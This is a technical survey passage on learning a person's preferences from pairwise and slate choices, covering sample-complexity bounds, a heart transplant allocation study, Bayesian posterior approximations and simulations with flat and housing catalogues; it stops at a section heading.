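The counting bound assumes that each answer can split the remaining candidates evenly, which is often impossible. For example, if no shared attributes link the flats' utilities, every flat except the best must lose at least once before the program can rule it out, even if the person never errs. A pick from k flats produces only k − 1 losers, so finding the best of a million flats takes 999,999 pairwise comparisons, or 250,000 picks from slates of five.

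Logistic errors make this worse, because one loss no longer rules a flat out. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, let the program settle for a near-best item, one that the person would pick over the true best with a probability above 1/2 − ε. If the program may fail with probability δ, the worst case takes on the order of

(N/ε²) × ln(1/δ)

picks. For 10,000 flats, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about three million, before a constant factor that the formula leaves out.

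A site that shows rows of suggestions such as "new this week" or "near a park" has to predict what the person would pick from many different subsets, not just find the single best item. Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multinomial Logits in O(n log n) time*, worked out how many answers it takes to predict the choice probabilities on every possible slate to within ε under a multinomial logit model, which is the logistic response model with a separate utility for each item. For a catalogue of N items, the number is on the order of N log N / ε² if the program can choose each question based on earlier answers, and at least on the order of N² log N / ε² if it must fix all its questions beforehand. Doubling the catalogue therefore slightly more than doubles the number of answers needed in the first case and more than quadruples it in the second.

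The algorithm first sorts the items roughly and groups those with similar utilities. It then compares each item with one representative of its group, and links the representatives by further comparisons. These links form short chains, so errors do not build up when the algorithm combines estimates to relate distant items.

The proof that no algorithm can do better uses a catalogue of N/2 closely matched pairs, each far better than the one before. When a slate mixes several pairs, the person almost always picks from the best pair on it, so the answer gives information only about that pair. Any algorithm therefore has to examine every pair separately, and larger slates don't help. The algorithm that matches this limit uses only pairwise comparisons, and larger slates would not improve the order of growth of the number of answers it needs.

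### What larger slates buy

Slates of five are no better than pairs, even though a pick from five items can carry more than twice as many bits. Saha and Gopalan's bound for finding a near-best item does not depend on the slate size k either. When a slate holds k nearly equal flats, each wins about one time in k, so evidence about any particular flat arrives slowly, which cancels the advantage of testing k flats at once. If the person instead ranks their top r items on the slate, the bound falls by a factor of r.

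Close competitors are the worst case, though, and most of a large catalogue is not in close competition. Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*, give a bound that depends on the actual items. Define an item's choice score as exp(γ × its utility), scaled so that the best item has a score of 1. The bound contains the factor

(sum of the k highest choice scores) / k

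If the k best items are equally good, this factor is 1, whatever the slate size. If one item is far ahead of the others, the factor is close to 1/k. If the runners-up score 0.1 each, the factor is 0.55 for pairs and 0.28 for slates of five, so slates of five would need about half as many picks, apart from a logarithmic term. This comparison counts every pick equally, although choosing from a larger slate takes more effort.

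Two results on ranking the whole catalogue seem to contradict each other. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, found that picks of a single winner are enough to rank N items after on the order of (N/ε²) × ln(N/δ) questions, again regardless of k. But Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, proved that the worst case takes at least on the order of

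V / (P_min × ε²)

picks. Their person perceives each item's utility with a random error of variance at most V and picks whichever item seems best. This covers the logistic model and many others, including errors that follow a bell curve. P_min is the probability of picking the least popular item. It can be as small as you like, so no bound in terms of N alone can hold. If the person ranks all the items each time, P_min drops out and the order is V/ε².

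The disagreement is mostly about what counts as an accurate ranking. For example, with γ = 1, a best flat with utility 0 and two poor flats with utilities −5 and −7 have choice scores of 1, 0.0067 and 0.0009. Saha and Gopalan measure accuracy by differences in choice score, so with ε = 0.01 a ranking may put the two poor flats in the wrong order and still count as accurate. Alovisetti and colleagues measure it by differences in utility, so the gap of 2 between the poor flats is far too large to ignore.

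Their program must also show every item every time, and the person would pick the poorest flat only about once in 1,100 choices. A program that could choose its slates could show the two poor flats alone, and the person would pick the better one 88% of the time. Saha and Gopalan's more lenient standard is more relevant to recommendation, since mixing up flats that nobody will be offered causes no regret.

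### Linear utility and the packing argument

When utility is linear, the number of answers needed depends on how precisely the program must know the d weights. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) use a packing argument to prove a lower bound on the number of answers needed to estimate every item's utility to within ε. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and the items are all those whose squared attributes sum to 1.

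First, pack as many weightings as possible into the space so that any two of them disagree by more than 2ε about the utility of some item. Since the weights sum to 1, only d − 1 of them can vary freely, and the number of weightings that fit is at least a constant times (1/ε)^(d−1). Next, count the possible records of answers. If the person can say "better", "worse" or "equal", Q comparisons produce at most 3^Q records. With fewer records than weightings, two weightings must share a record, and the program will give the same estimate for both. That estimate cannot be within ε of each, because the two are more than 2ε apart. So

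Q ≥ (d − 1) × log₃(1/ε) + a constant that depends on d

which is on the order of d × log(1/ε). With six attributes and ε = 0.05, the first term is 13.6, and halving ε adds only about three answers.

Neither this bound nor the resulting regret depends on N, the number of items. If a program estimates every utility to within ε, it can overrate its recommendation by at most ε and underrate the best item by at most ε, so its regret is at most 2ε. The bound on the number of answers also applies to Bayesian programs if they must succeed for every possible weighting, although a good prior can lower the average number of answers needed.

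Getting close to this number depends on choosing the questions. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, compared a program that receives random pairs with one that chooses its own. If the answers contain no errors, random pairs are enough to predict most of a person's future choices, but for many distributions of pairs they do not reveal the weights, because they seldom test the trade-offs that matter. With logistic errors, even prediction can take a number of answers exponential in 1/ε, since the random pairs may all be near-ties. A program that chooses its own pairs can learn the weights efficiently with or without errors. According to Zilberstein and colleagues, it needs on the order of d × log(d/ε) answers when there are no errors, close to the lower bound.

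A similar contrast holds for existing items. In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) represented items as points in a space of d dimensions and assumed that each person prefers items closer to their own ideal point. Sorting N unrelated items takes about N × log₂ N comparisons, or 133,000 for 10,000 flats. In their model, the number of possible rankings grows only like N^(2d), and well-chosen comparisons recover a typical ranking after slightly more than d × log N answers on average, which is around a hundred for 10,000 flats in eight dimensions. If the pairs were chosen at random, the program would need to ask about almost all 50 million of them.

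### Sieving a fixed list

Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles*, find the best item on a fixed list under linear utility by inferring comparisons that nobody has made. For example, if a person prefers flat A to flat B, then any flat that differs from A in the same direction as B does, by however much, must also be worse than A. Their method repeats two steps until only a few items remain:

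1. Draw a random sample of the remaining items, and have the person sort it through pairwise comparisons.
2. Keep the best item in the sample, and discard every other item that must be worse than it given the sorted order, whatever the weights.

The sample size depends on the list's conic dimension, q. This is the length of the longest sequence of items, from best to worst, in which the order of the earlier items never determines how the next one compares with the first. A sample of about 2q items is enough to eliminate half the list on average.

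To see why, we can go through the N remaining items from best to worst. An item survives if the sampled items before it do not determine how it compares with the best of the sample. Each such item that is itself in the sample extends a sequence of the kind that defines q, so the sample contains at most q of them. Each item is in the sample with probability 2q/N, so the expected number of survivors is at most q divided by 2q/N, which is N/2.

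The list halves each time, so the whole search takes on the order of q × log q × log N comparisons. The exact conic dimension can be large, but an approximate version is enough to find a near-best item. For attributes of bounded size, this version is on the order of d × log(1/ε), so the number of comparisons grows only logarithmically with N.

The same method works when there are too many combinations to list. For example, a holiday with 30 optional extras has about a billion possible versions. For any family of combinations of n parts, the number of comparisons needed grows roughly as n², even if there are 2^n combinations. The computing time may still grow exponentially, so the method may be too slow to use even when it needs few comparisons.

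### The heart transplant study

Zilberstein and colleagues applied these ideas to a policy for allocating donor hearts in the United States. Earlier studies had asked people which of two patients should get priority, but this one asked about the results of whole policies on six measures: life years gained per donor heart, one-year survival among waiting patients who receive no transplant, the share of patients who receive a transplant within a year, transplant rates for socio-economically and for biologically disadvantaged patients, and the distance each heart travels. A participant saw two such profiles and chose one or "too close to call".

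The researchers compared several ways to choose the questions. The cutting-plane method keeps track of the region of weightings that fit the answers so far. It finds a central point in this region and constructs two profiles that someone with those weights would value equally, so the answer cuts the region near its centre. The two profiles differ along the direction in which the weights seem most uncertain, which makes the answer more informative. This method usually works quickly, but there is no guaranteed limit on how many questions it will take, and it can stall before it reaches high accuracy.

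Their second method applies sieving to a grid of millions of invented profiles. All the profiles have the same length, in the sense that their squared attributes sum to 1, so a person's favourite has its attributes in the same proportions as their weights. Finding the favourite therefore reveals the weights. The expected number of questions is at most on the order of

d² × log²(1/ε) × log(d × log(1/ε))

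which is more than the square of the lower bound.

The hybrid method begins with up to 30 cutting-plane questions. If the weights are still too uncertain, it discards every profile that could not be the favourite under any remaining weighting and sieves the rest. It has the same guarantee as sieving, except that it may take up to 30 more questions.

The simulations used six attributes, 20 random weightings for each level of accuracy and at most 250 questions. Asking random questions never reached the target accuracy. Sieving alone took over 100 questions at the stricter levels, and the cutting-plane method took up to about 50. The hybrid needed fewer questions than either, and fewer than an older method that minimises worst-case regret. It roughly matched Ge and colleagues' algorithm, which searches one attribute at a time.

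All three methods are non-Bayesian and keep a set of possible weightings without probabilities, so one wrong answer could exclude the true weighting, as in the noiseless response model. To prevent this, the researchers treat "A is better than B" as meaning only that A is not worse than B by more than a small margin. Sieving combines many answers into one inference, so their errors can add up. The program therefore also limits the total weight it gives to the answers in any one inference. If the limit is 4 and the margin is 0.01, these errors add at most 0.04 to the tolerance, which is how much better a discarded profile can be than the one the program kept.

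With simulated errors, the hybrid's estimates of the weights were 30% closer to the true values than those of Ge and colleagues' algorithm, but the errors still reduced its accuracy. When the random error in a comparison could be as large as 0.1, the hybrid's estimation error was below 0.35, compared with a target of 0.05. The simulated users made mistakes only between profiles of similar utility. They never made accidental clicks on the wrong button, which the constant-error model allows for.

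The researchers recruited real people from academic communities to answer the questions. Twenty-six finished, after an average of 39.8 comparisons and a range of 17 to 74. Another 22, nearly half of the participants, gave up after an average of 8.3 comparisons, and the study excluded them. The average of about 40 therefore applies only to people who were willing to continue.

Each participant who finished then answered 10 more random comparisons. The estimated weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% after the researchers excluded answers of "too close to call". When they also allowed errors on pairs whose estimated utilities differed by no more than 0.1, the figure rose to 93.6%, so most of the errors were on near-ties. The researchers also gave language models the written explanations that 13 participants had provided for some of their choices. The best model predicted 79.2% of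 these participants' answers, compared with 82.3% for the linear utility function.

On average, participants gave life years gained a weight of 0.37 and survival on the waiting list 0.28. The researchers trained an allocation policy to maximise the averaged utility function and ran it on records from April to December 2019. It achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. Both percentages are calculated with the participants' weights, so they measure how well the optimisation worked and depend on 26 academics' views of what matters.

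### Smooth utilities that are not linear

Much of this efficiency comes from assuming that utility is linear. If a program assumes only that more of each attribute is never worse, the number of answers it needs can grow exponentially with d. Zilberstein and colleagues prove this for finding the option with the highest total utility for two people.

Smoothness is a middle course. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which similar items tend to have similar utilities. A formula called a kernel specifies how quickly the similarity fades with distance. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, use the same kernels but prove their result for any fixed utility function that is smooth enough by the kernel's standard. The person answers T pairwise comparisons according to the logistic model. Each question adds to the regret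 according to how far the two items shown fall short of the best one, and the total is at most on the order of

√(Γ(T) × T)

apart from logarithmic factors. Γ(T) is the maximum information gain, the most that T observations could reveal about the utility function. For very smooth kernels it grows only like a power of log T, but for rougher ones it grows like a power of T itself. The average regret per question is then √(Γ(T)/T), so bringing it down to ε takes about Γ(T)/ε² comparisons. The items can form a continuous space or a very large list.

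This is the same order of growth as the best results for programs that receive a noisy numerical score for each item. Near a tie with γ = 1, a utility gap of one unit changes the probability of a pick by about 0.25, while the randomness of a yes-or-no answer has a standard deviation of 0.5. One comparison is therefore about as informative as a numerical estimate of the gap with a standard deviation of 2. This equivalence doesn't depend on the number of questions, so using comparisons instead of scores changes the constant factor but not the order of growth. The constant can still be large. If a person could state the gap with a standard deviation of 0.2, one such number would be as informative as 100 comparisons.

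Comparisons are much less informative when one item is clearly better, because the answer is almost certain beforehand. With utilities between −5 and 5, the probability of a pick can be over 5,000 times less sensitive to the difference in utility than near a tie. An earlier bound contained the square of a number that reflects this worst case and exceeds 22,000. Kayal and colleagues remove this factor by working in rounds. In each round, the program asks about the pairs it is least certain of, then eliminates items that are unlikely to be the best. The remaining items are increasingly similar in utility, so later questions are close to ties.

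### Existing items and invented ones

The results differ in whether they allow questions about made-up options or only about real ones. For example, a flat-finding site can ask only about the flats it lists, unless it describes imaginary ones.

| Result | What the program learns | Order of growth | Items in the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and Gopalan | A near-best item, unrelated utilities | N/ε² | Existing |
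| Chierichetti and colleagues | Choice probabilities on every slate | N log N / ε² | Existing |
| Alovisetti and colleagues | A full ranking from single picks | V / (P_min ε²) | Existing, all shown each time |
| Jamieson and Nowak | A full ranking in d dimensions | d log N, on average | Existing |
| Cohen-Addad and colleagues | The best item, linear utility | q log q log N | Existing |
| Ge and colleagues | The weights, without errors | d log(d/ε) | Invented |
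| Zilberstein and colleagues | The weights, by sieving | d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε)) | Invented |
| Kayal and colleagues | A near-best item, smooth utility | Γ(T)/ε² | Any in the space or list searched |

The accuracy ε refers to different quantities in different rows, so the formulas do not give directly comparable numbers.

Invented items help most when the aim is to learn the weights themselves. To measure how much extra rent a shorter commute is worth, a program needs two flats that differ only in rent and commute, and by nearly the right amounts. The listing may contain no such pair. The heart study needed precise weights because it would apply them to policies that did not yet exist. A site that only has to recommend one of its current flats needs less precision, because a difference in the weights that no pair of listed flats would reveal does not change how the person ranks those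 flats.

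## Representing and updating the belief about utility

With only two kinds of tenant, a program can update its belief by multiplying two pairs of numbers and dividing by a sum. Real weights vary continuously, so the sum becomes an integral over every possible weighting. After Q pairwise answers with logistic errors, the posterior density is

p(w | answers) = (1/Z) × p(w) × Π 1 / (1 + exp(−γ w·z)), taking the product over the Q answers

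Here z lists the attribute differences between the item the person picked and the one they rejected, so w·z is the difference in utility. The integral Z makes the total probability 1.

No simple formula gives Z. If people reported utilities as numbers with bell-curve errors, a bell-curve prior would lead to a bell-curve posterior, because the product of two bell curves is another bell curve. When people make choices instead, each answer multiplies the prior by another S-shaped logistic curve, and the result is not a bell curve. The program can still compare any two weightings, since Z cancels out of the ratio. Averages over all weightings are difficult to compute, and these include expected utility, EUS and EVOI.

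A program that kept only the most likely weighting would avoid the integral, but it would then be certain of its recommendation, so every question would have an EVOI of zero. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) give another reason to track uncertainty in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They prove that when people make mistakes, an AI assistant remains under human supervision only if it models its uncertainty about the person's utility function.

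### Grids and particles

A grid allows g values for each of the d weights and stores a probability for every combination. After each choice between two options, the program applies Bayes' rule at every grid point, which takes about g^d × d steps regardless of how many answers came before. The grid fails when d is large. It also fails when the posterior becomes narrower than the spacing between grid points, because nearly all the probability is then on one point and further answers cannot refine the estimate.

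Particles replace the grid with m weightings drawn from the prior. The update is the same, but it takes only m × d steps. The weights on the particles soon become unequal, however, and a few particles end up dominating every average. The usual measure of this is the effective number of particles:

effective number = 1 / Σ (particle weight)², with the particle weights summing to 1

It equals m when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight.

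Suppose 1,000 particles start with equal weights, and each answer favours a different half of them, independently of the earlier answers. If answers are noiseless, each one eliminates half the remaining particles. With the logistic probabilities from the first worked example, 0.88 for the favoured half and 0.12 for the other, each answer multiplies the effective number of particles by 0.63.

| Answers | Effective particles, noiseless | Effective particles, logistic |
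|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 500 | 633 |
| 3 | 125 | 254 |
| 5 | 31 | 102 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 15 | 0 | 1 |

This is particle degeneracy. Good questions bring it on faster, because an answer that teaches the program a lot also contradicts many particles.

A particle approximation gets worse with more attributes because the particles have more space to cover. Suppose the answers have narrowed every weight to a fifth of its original range. With one unknown weight, about 200 of the 1,000 particles lie in the remaining range, but with three weights, only about eight do. With eight weights, the program would need about 390,000 particles to have an average of one in that range, and 39 million to have an average of a hundred.

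Resampling is the standard remedy. The program draws m new particles from the old ones, with probability proportional to weight, and gives them all equal weight. But if ten particles held nearly all the weight, the new set consists mostly of copies of those ten. To get different particles, the program has to move each one at random in a way that preserves the posterior distribution. Each move requires recalculating the probability of all Q answers, so one round of moves takes about m × Q × d steps, and the program usually needs many rounds.

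Viappiani and Boutilier measured how long this takes. They used 50,000 particles and redrew them by slice sampling, which repeatedly picks a random height below the posterior density at the current point and moves to a random point where the density is above that height. Reweighting took less than a second. Redrawing took 30 to 60 seconds, and they typically had to redraw every four to eight answers, which averages roughly 4 to 15 seconds per question. If each answer halved the effective number of particles, eight answers would reduce it from 50,000 to about 195. Choosing a slate took 0.01 to 0.03 seconds with query iteration and 0.03 to 0.13 seconds with greedy search.

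In these tests, redrawing the particles that represent the posterior therefore took longer than searching the catalogue, but the largest catalogue had only 506 items. If the time for greedy search grew in proportion to the number of items, choosing a pair from a million items would take about two minutes, longer than redrawing the particles.

Stanley and colleagues compared posteriors computed with particles to posteriors computed on a full grid, using utility functions with one to nine parameters and nine grid values for each. Fifty simulated observers each watched 20 choices. The two posteriors had a correlation above 0.993 in every case, and the particle method was typically orders of magnitude faster. However, the researchers drew the particles from the grid itself, using between 5% and 95% of its points. With nine parameters, the grid has 387 million points, so even 5% is 19 million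 particles. The result shows that a sample of the grid can approximate the full-grid posterior, but not that a fixed number of particles is enough as the number of parameters grows.

### Bell curves and other simple shapes

Another approach is to replace the posterior with a distribution that a few numbers describe. The Laplace approximation uses a normal distribution centred on the posterior's peak. The program finds the most likely weighting, then measures how sharply the density falls away from it:

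precision = prior precision + γ² Σ p(1 − p) z zᵀ, summing over the Q answers

Precision is the inverse of the covariance matrix, a d × d table that records how uncertain each weight is and how the weights vary together. For each answer, p is the probability that a person with the most likely weights would have given it. A nearly certain answer adds almost nothing to the precision, because its contribution is scaled by p(1 − p), which is close to zero.

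With a normal prior, the posterior has only one peak, and each step towards it takes about Q × d² + d³ operations. The method uses no particles, so it easily handles dozens of attributes.

The Laplace approximation is inaccurate when the posterior is skewed, because it assumes symmetry. Take a single weight with a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one answer with γz = 4, which suggests that the weight is positive. The true posterior is skewed to the right, with a mean of 0.73 and a 13% chance that the weight is negative. The Laplace approximation is centred on the posterior's peak at 0.49 and gives a 21% chance that the weight is negative. A program using it would underestimate how much the person cares about the attribute.

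A variational approximation instead searches a family of simple distributions for the one closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness heavily penalises putting probability where the posterior has almost none, so the chosen distribution tends to be too narrow and to understate the uncertainty about the person's utility.

In *Preference Construction*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this method for weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. They chose the family of Dirichlet distributions, which cover exactly such weights and need only one number per weight. At each step, the program draws sample weightings from its current approximation, estimates which adjustment would bring the approximation closer to the posterior, and adjusts it slightly. It takes up to 500 steps with 10,000 samples each, and checks every sample against all Q answers. The work therefore grows with Q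 × d, but an update took under a second on a server with four graphics processors.

In one dataset, the program's basic estimate of each adjustment had a median variance of 7.35. Drawing standard normal noise and transforming it into weights lowered this to 0.02. A Dirichlet distribution cannot represent every pattern of dependence between weights. Any two of its weights are negatively correlated, so if the answers show that the weights on floor area and storage are either both high or both low, the approximation cannot capture this.

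### Using a fast posterior to look ahead

Planning several questions ahead requires a posterior for every imagined series of answers, which is hopeless at 30 seconds each. Wang and colleagues combined their faster update with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method known from programs that play Go. Before each question, the program runs 300 simulations of the rest of the interview:

1. It follows a sequence of questions it has already explored, favouring those that scored well or that it has seldom tried.
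2. It adds a question that it has not yet tried at that point.
3. It fills the remaining turns with random questions and predicts the person's answers from its current belief.
4. It calculates how much the whole sequence would reduce the variance of the posterior, and credits that reduction to each explored question along the way.

It then asks the question with the highest average score.

The tests used simulated people, 6 to 10 items, 2 to 5 attributes, and 2 to 8 questions. Tree search left a lower posterior variance than each of five rival rules in 465 to 477 of 640 runs (about 73% to 75%), and a lower variance than random questions in 588. The rival rules were designed to reduce other measures of uncertainty, but tree search usually did better on those too. In 408 runs, for example, it left less uncertainty about pairwise preferences than the one-step rule meant to reduce it.

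It is less clear how much of this advantage came from looking ahead. None of the rival rules chose the question that would reduce variance most in one step, so the advantage could partly come from targeting variance. Two of the rival rules did not improve significantly when they were extended from looking one question ahead to two. The study measured uncertainty about the person's preferences, not the regret of a recommendation.

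The method also would not transfer directly to a large catalogue. Ten items form 45 pairs, so 300 simulations can try each pair as the next question several times. With 10,000 flats, 300 simulations could try only 300 of the 50 million pairs, once each. Even with ten items, the person could wait five minutes for each question if each simulation took a second to compute its posterior.

### When utility is not linear

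Gaussian processes remove the assumption of linear utility. The program tracks a joint normal distribution over the items' utilities instead of over d weights, and the kernel sets how strongly any two utilities are correlated.

With logistic answers, the belief is again no longer normal, so the program needs a Laplace or variational approximation. The amount of computation now depends on n, the number of different items the person has seen, which is at most k × Q. Each step towards the peak of the belief takes about n³ operations. This is trivial after 20 pairwise answers, when n is at most 40, but not after several thousand. To recommend an item, the program must also compute the expected utility of every item in the catalogue, which takes about N × n operations.

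Gaussian processes typically fail when there are many attributes, because no two items are very similar. Suppose each attribute is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the kernel is exp(−2 × squared distance). At the typical distance between two random items, the correlation between their utilities is 0.51 with two attributes, 0.07 with eight and 0.001 with twenty. With twenty attributes, knowing a person's opinion of one item barely helps to predict their opinion of the others.

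The posterior has an exact form in one case, when the errors follow a normal distribution instead of a logistic one. It is then a skewed normal distribution, which is the prior's bell curve multiplied by a factor that favours values consistent with the answers. This holds for both linear weights and Gaussian processes. In the one-weight example above, the closest normal error model gives a mean of 0.73 and a 13% chance of a negative weight, the same as the logistic posterior to the digits shown. The constant corresponding to Z is now the probability that Q correlated normal variables are all positive. This is easy to compute for one answer, but for dozens the program has to estimate it by simulation, so the exact form helps most in short interviews.

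The table below compares the computation needed to update the belief after a 20th pairwise answer about items with eight attributes. The comparison uses ten grid values per weight, 50,000 particles, 100 rounds of moves when redrawing particles, ten steps to find a peak, and the sampling settings of Wang and colleagues.

| Method | Order of steps | Steps in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | g^d × d | 8 × 10⁸ |
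| Particles, reweighting | m × d | 4 × 10⁵ |
| Particles, redrawing | m × Q × d × rounds | 8 × 10⁸ |
| Laplace | (Q × d² + d³) × steps | 2 × 10⁴ |
| Variational | samples × Q × d × steps | 8 × 10⁸ |
| Gaussian process, Laplace | n³ × steps | 6 × 10⁵ |

Two more attributes would raise the grid's figure to 10¹¹, but would raise the figures for redrawing and the variational method only to 10⁹. In practice, redrawing may also need more rounds or more particles as d grows.

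### Keeping only the weights that fit the answers

A program can avoid probabilities by keeping the region of weightings that agree with every answer. Each answer adds one linear inequality, w·z ≥ 0, so the region is a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides. This method uses no samples that could degenerate or need redrawing. If answers are noiseless and the prior is uniform, the Bayesian posterior is uniform over the same region.

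Without probabilities there is no expected utility, so the program needs another way to choose a recommendation. Minimax regret picks the item whose regret would be smallest in the worst case:

maximum regret(x) = max [u(y; w) − u(x; w)], over all items y and all weightings w in the region

In the example with flats A, B and C, suppose the weight on space can be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, with the rest on closeness. C's maximum regret is 0.3, while A's and B's are 1.0, so the program recommends C. If the tenant then picks A over B, the weight on space must be at least 0.5. The program switches to A, whose maximum regret is now 0.2. A common rule is to ask the person next to choose between the recommended item and the one that causes its maximum regret, here A and C.

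Viappiani and Boutilier tested an extension of this rule to larger slates on 187 student rentals, with simulated users who made no mistakes. With slates of three, the program needed about 35 questions to prove that its recommendation was the best, although it had usually found that item by about the 25th. With slates of five, it needed about 20 questions and had usually found the item by about the 10th. Choosing a slate took 0.3 to 3.4 seconds across their three catalogues, which is slower than the Bayesian heuristics, but the total time per question was generally shorter because there were no particles to redraw. The method also handled products assembled from 15 yes-or-no features in 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, without listing the valid combinations, which averaged over 5,000.

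To learn the weights themselves, polyhedral methods choose questions that cut the region of possible weights roughly in half, much like the cutting-plane method in the heart transplant study. In the classical 2004 version, successive cuts can be almost parallel, which leaves the region narrow in one direction and wide in another.

Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, guarantee progress by fixing the cuts first. Their program finds the smallest ball that contains the region and makes d − 1 cuts through its centre, all at right angles to one another. (The weights sum to 1, so only d − 1 of them are free.) For each cut, it obtains a suitable pair of invented products by solving a few linear equations. Whatever the answers, what remains of the ball fits inside a smaller one:

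new radius ≤ old radius × √(1 − 1/(d − 1))

With three attributes, two questions shrink the radius by at least 29%. With six, five questions shrink it by at least 11%. If the weights are non-negative, then by the paper's formula the error is at most 0.05 after 20 questions for three attributes and 165 for six. These are worst-case figures, and the number of questions grows roughly as d² × log(1/ε), where d is the number of attributes and ε is the allowed error. In one test on a very elongated region, the classical method left the range of one weight unchanged for the first four questions, while the new method narrowed the range of every weight. After 12 questions the two methods differed little. Finding the smallest ball can be slow when there are many attributes, because the ball must contain every corner of the region, and even a simple box has 2^d corners.

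Wei and colleagues assume that people never answer wrongly. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people who face the same choice between gambles twice choose the same option only about 75% to 85% of the time. If errors are independent and equally likely on every question, this corresponds to an error rate of 8% to 15%. The chance that at least one of ten answers is wrong is then 57% to 79%, and a single wrong answer excludes the true weights. Choices between flats may be more consistent, but polyhedral methods select questions on which a person with central weights would be indifferent, and people err most when they value the options almost equally.

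The program may not detect a mistaken answer. Suppose a commute-first tenant, whose weight on space is 0.25, picks A over B by mistake and then correctly picks C over A. These answers are consistent with any weight on space from 0.5 to 0.6. C is the best flat throughout that range, so the program recommends C with a guaranteed regret of zero, but the true regret is 0.3. After the same answers, the Bayesian program from the first example, with γ = 2, would do worse by recommending A, which has a true regret of 1.0. However, it would still give the commute-first type a probability of 0.23 and calculate an expected regret of 0.23, which is a reason to ask more questions.

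Wang and colleagues compared their variational posterior with uniform sampling from the consistent region, on eight datasets of 14 to 118 items. They gave both methods 20 to 80 pairwise answers from simulated people, after reversing some of the answers about pairs with nearly equal utilities. When answers contradicted one another, uniform sampling first discarded the ones most likely to have caused the contradiction. The scores below are the probability that each method gave to the correct order of two items, averaged over all pairs and then over the eight datasets.

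| Wrong answers | Variational posterior | Consistent region |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.923 | 0.928 |
| 10% | 0.914 | 0.912 |
| 20% | 0.903 | 0.890 |
| 30% | 0.888 | 0.863 |

When none of the answers were wrong, the region method did better on seven of the eight datasets. When 10% or more were wrong, the variational posterior did better on all eight, although at 10% the difference was tiny. The Bayesian program may have been at a disadvantage when the answers were correct, because its response model amounts to γ = 1 with utilities between 0 and 1, which makes the probability of a mistake at least 27%. On two datasets, the region method became slightly less accurate as the number of answers rose from 60 to 80, because more answers also meant more wrong ones.

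A method can allow for errors in the person's choices without computing a posterior. Chen and Liu find the single utility function that makes the observed choices most likely, and estimate the size of the person's errors at the same time. They assume no fixed formula for the utility function, only that it is increasing, has diminishing returns, and is never too steep. The search cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the global one. But the method produces a single best estimate rather than a distribution, so choosing the next question by EVOI would still require adding a measure of uncertainty.

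## Simulations with catalogues of up to a million items

Step counts and worst-case bounds leave open how many answers a program needs in an ordinary run. Interviews with real people cannot settle this directly, because nobody knows a real person's weights and so nobody can compute the regret. Researchers therefore test elicitation programs on artificial users:

1. They draw a set of weights at random. These are the artificial user's true weights, which the program never sees.
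2. The program chooses a slate, and the artificial user picks an item according to a response model.
3. The program updates its belief and names its current recommendation. The researchers use the true weights to compute its regret.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of questions, then average the results over many artificial users.

Simulated users don't need to be paid and complete every session. But their answers follow the response model exactly, usually the same model the program uses for its updates, and their weights usually come from the program's prior. A simulation can therefore show whether a program finds good questions quickly, but not whether people behave as the program assumes.

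### A few hundred items

Viappiani and Boutilier ran their Bayesian methods on three small catalogues: 81 invented items covering every combination of four three-valued features, 187 student rentals with ten features, and 506 entries with 14 features from a Boston housing dataset. They gave the program the correct prior and averaged the results over 20 to 50 artificial users.

When the user answered pairwise questions about the rentals without mistakes, the program found the user's best flat after roughly 10 to 15 answers. The theoretical minimum for 187 equally likely candidates is 8. Greedy search did almost as well as an exact search for the best shortlist, and query iteration did slightly worse. Showing the three flats with the highest expected utility worked poorly in the early rounds but later caught up with query iteration.

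The exact search was far slower, as these average times for choosing one slate show.

| Catalogue | Slate size | Exact search | Greedy search | Query iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 items | 2 | 1.22 s | 0.03 s | 0.01 s |
| 81 items | 3 | 36.21 s | 0.03 s | 0.01 s |
| 81 items | 5 | 289.21 s | 0.04 s | 0.01 s |
| 187 items | 2 | 2.55 s | 0.06 s | 0.01 s |
| 187 items | 3 | 97.95 s | 0.07 s | 0.01 s |
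| 506 items | 2 | 41.26 s | 0.06 s | 0.01 s |

If the time for exact search grows with the number of pairs, searching a catalogue of 10,000 flats would take about four and a half hours per question. The times exclude updating the belief, which took longer than greedy search or query iteration in these tests.

Mistakes by the artificial users had less effect than the theory allows. Across all pairs of rentals at γ = 10, logistic errors lowered a pair's worth as a shortlist by 0.009 on average, compared with a worst-case bound of 0.028. On the same rentals with slates of three, greedy search found the best flat in about 5 answers at γ = 20 and about 12 at γ = 5, while query iteration from sampled starting slates took 8 and 10 answers respectively. Errors also limited how long a shortlist should be, since with noisy choices the worth of the greedy shortlist peaked at eight flats and then slowly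 fell.

On the Boston data at γ = 5, greedy search usually found the best house, but in a small number of runs it settled on an inferior one and stayed there until the simulation ended. A guarantee on the quality of each question therefore did not ensure a good final result. Query iteration from sampled starts did well in the same setting. Viappiani and Boutilier do not explain why greedy search stalled. The reason may be that it has no random element, so it can keep returning to the same few pairs once mistakes have pushed the belief in the wrong direction.

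### Letting the items move freely

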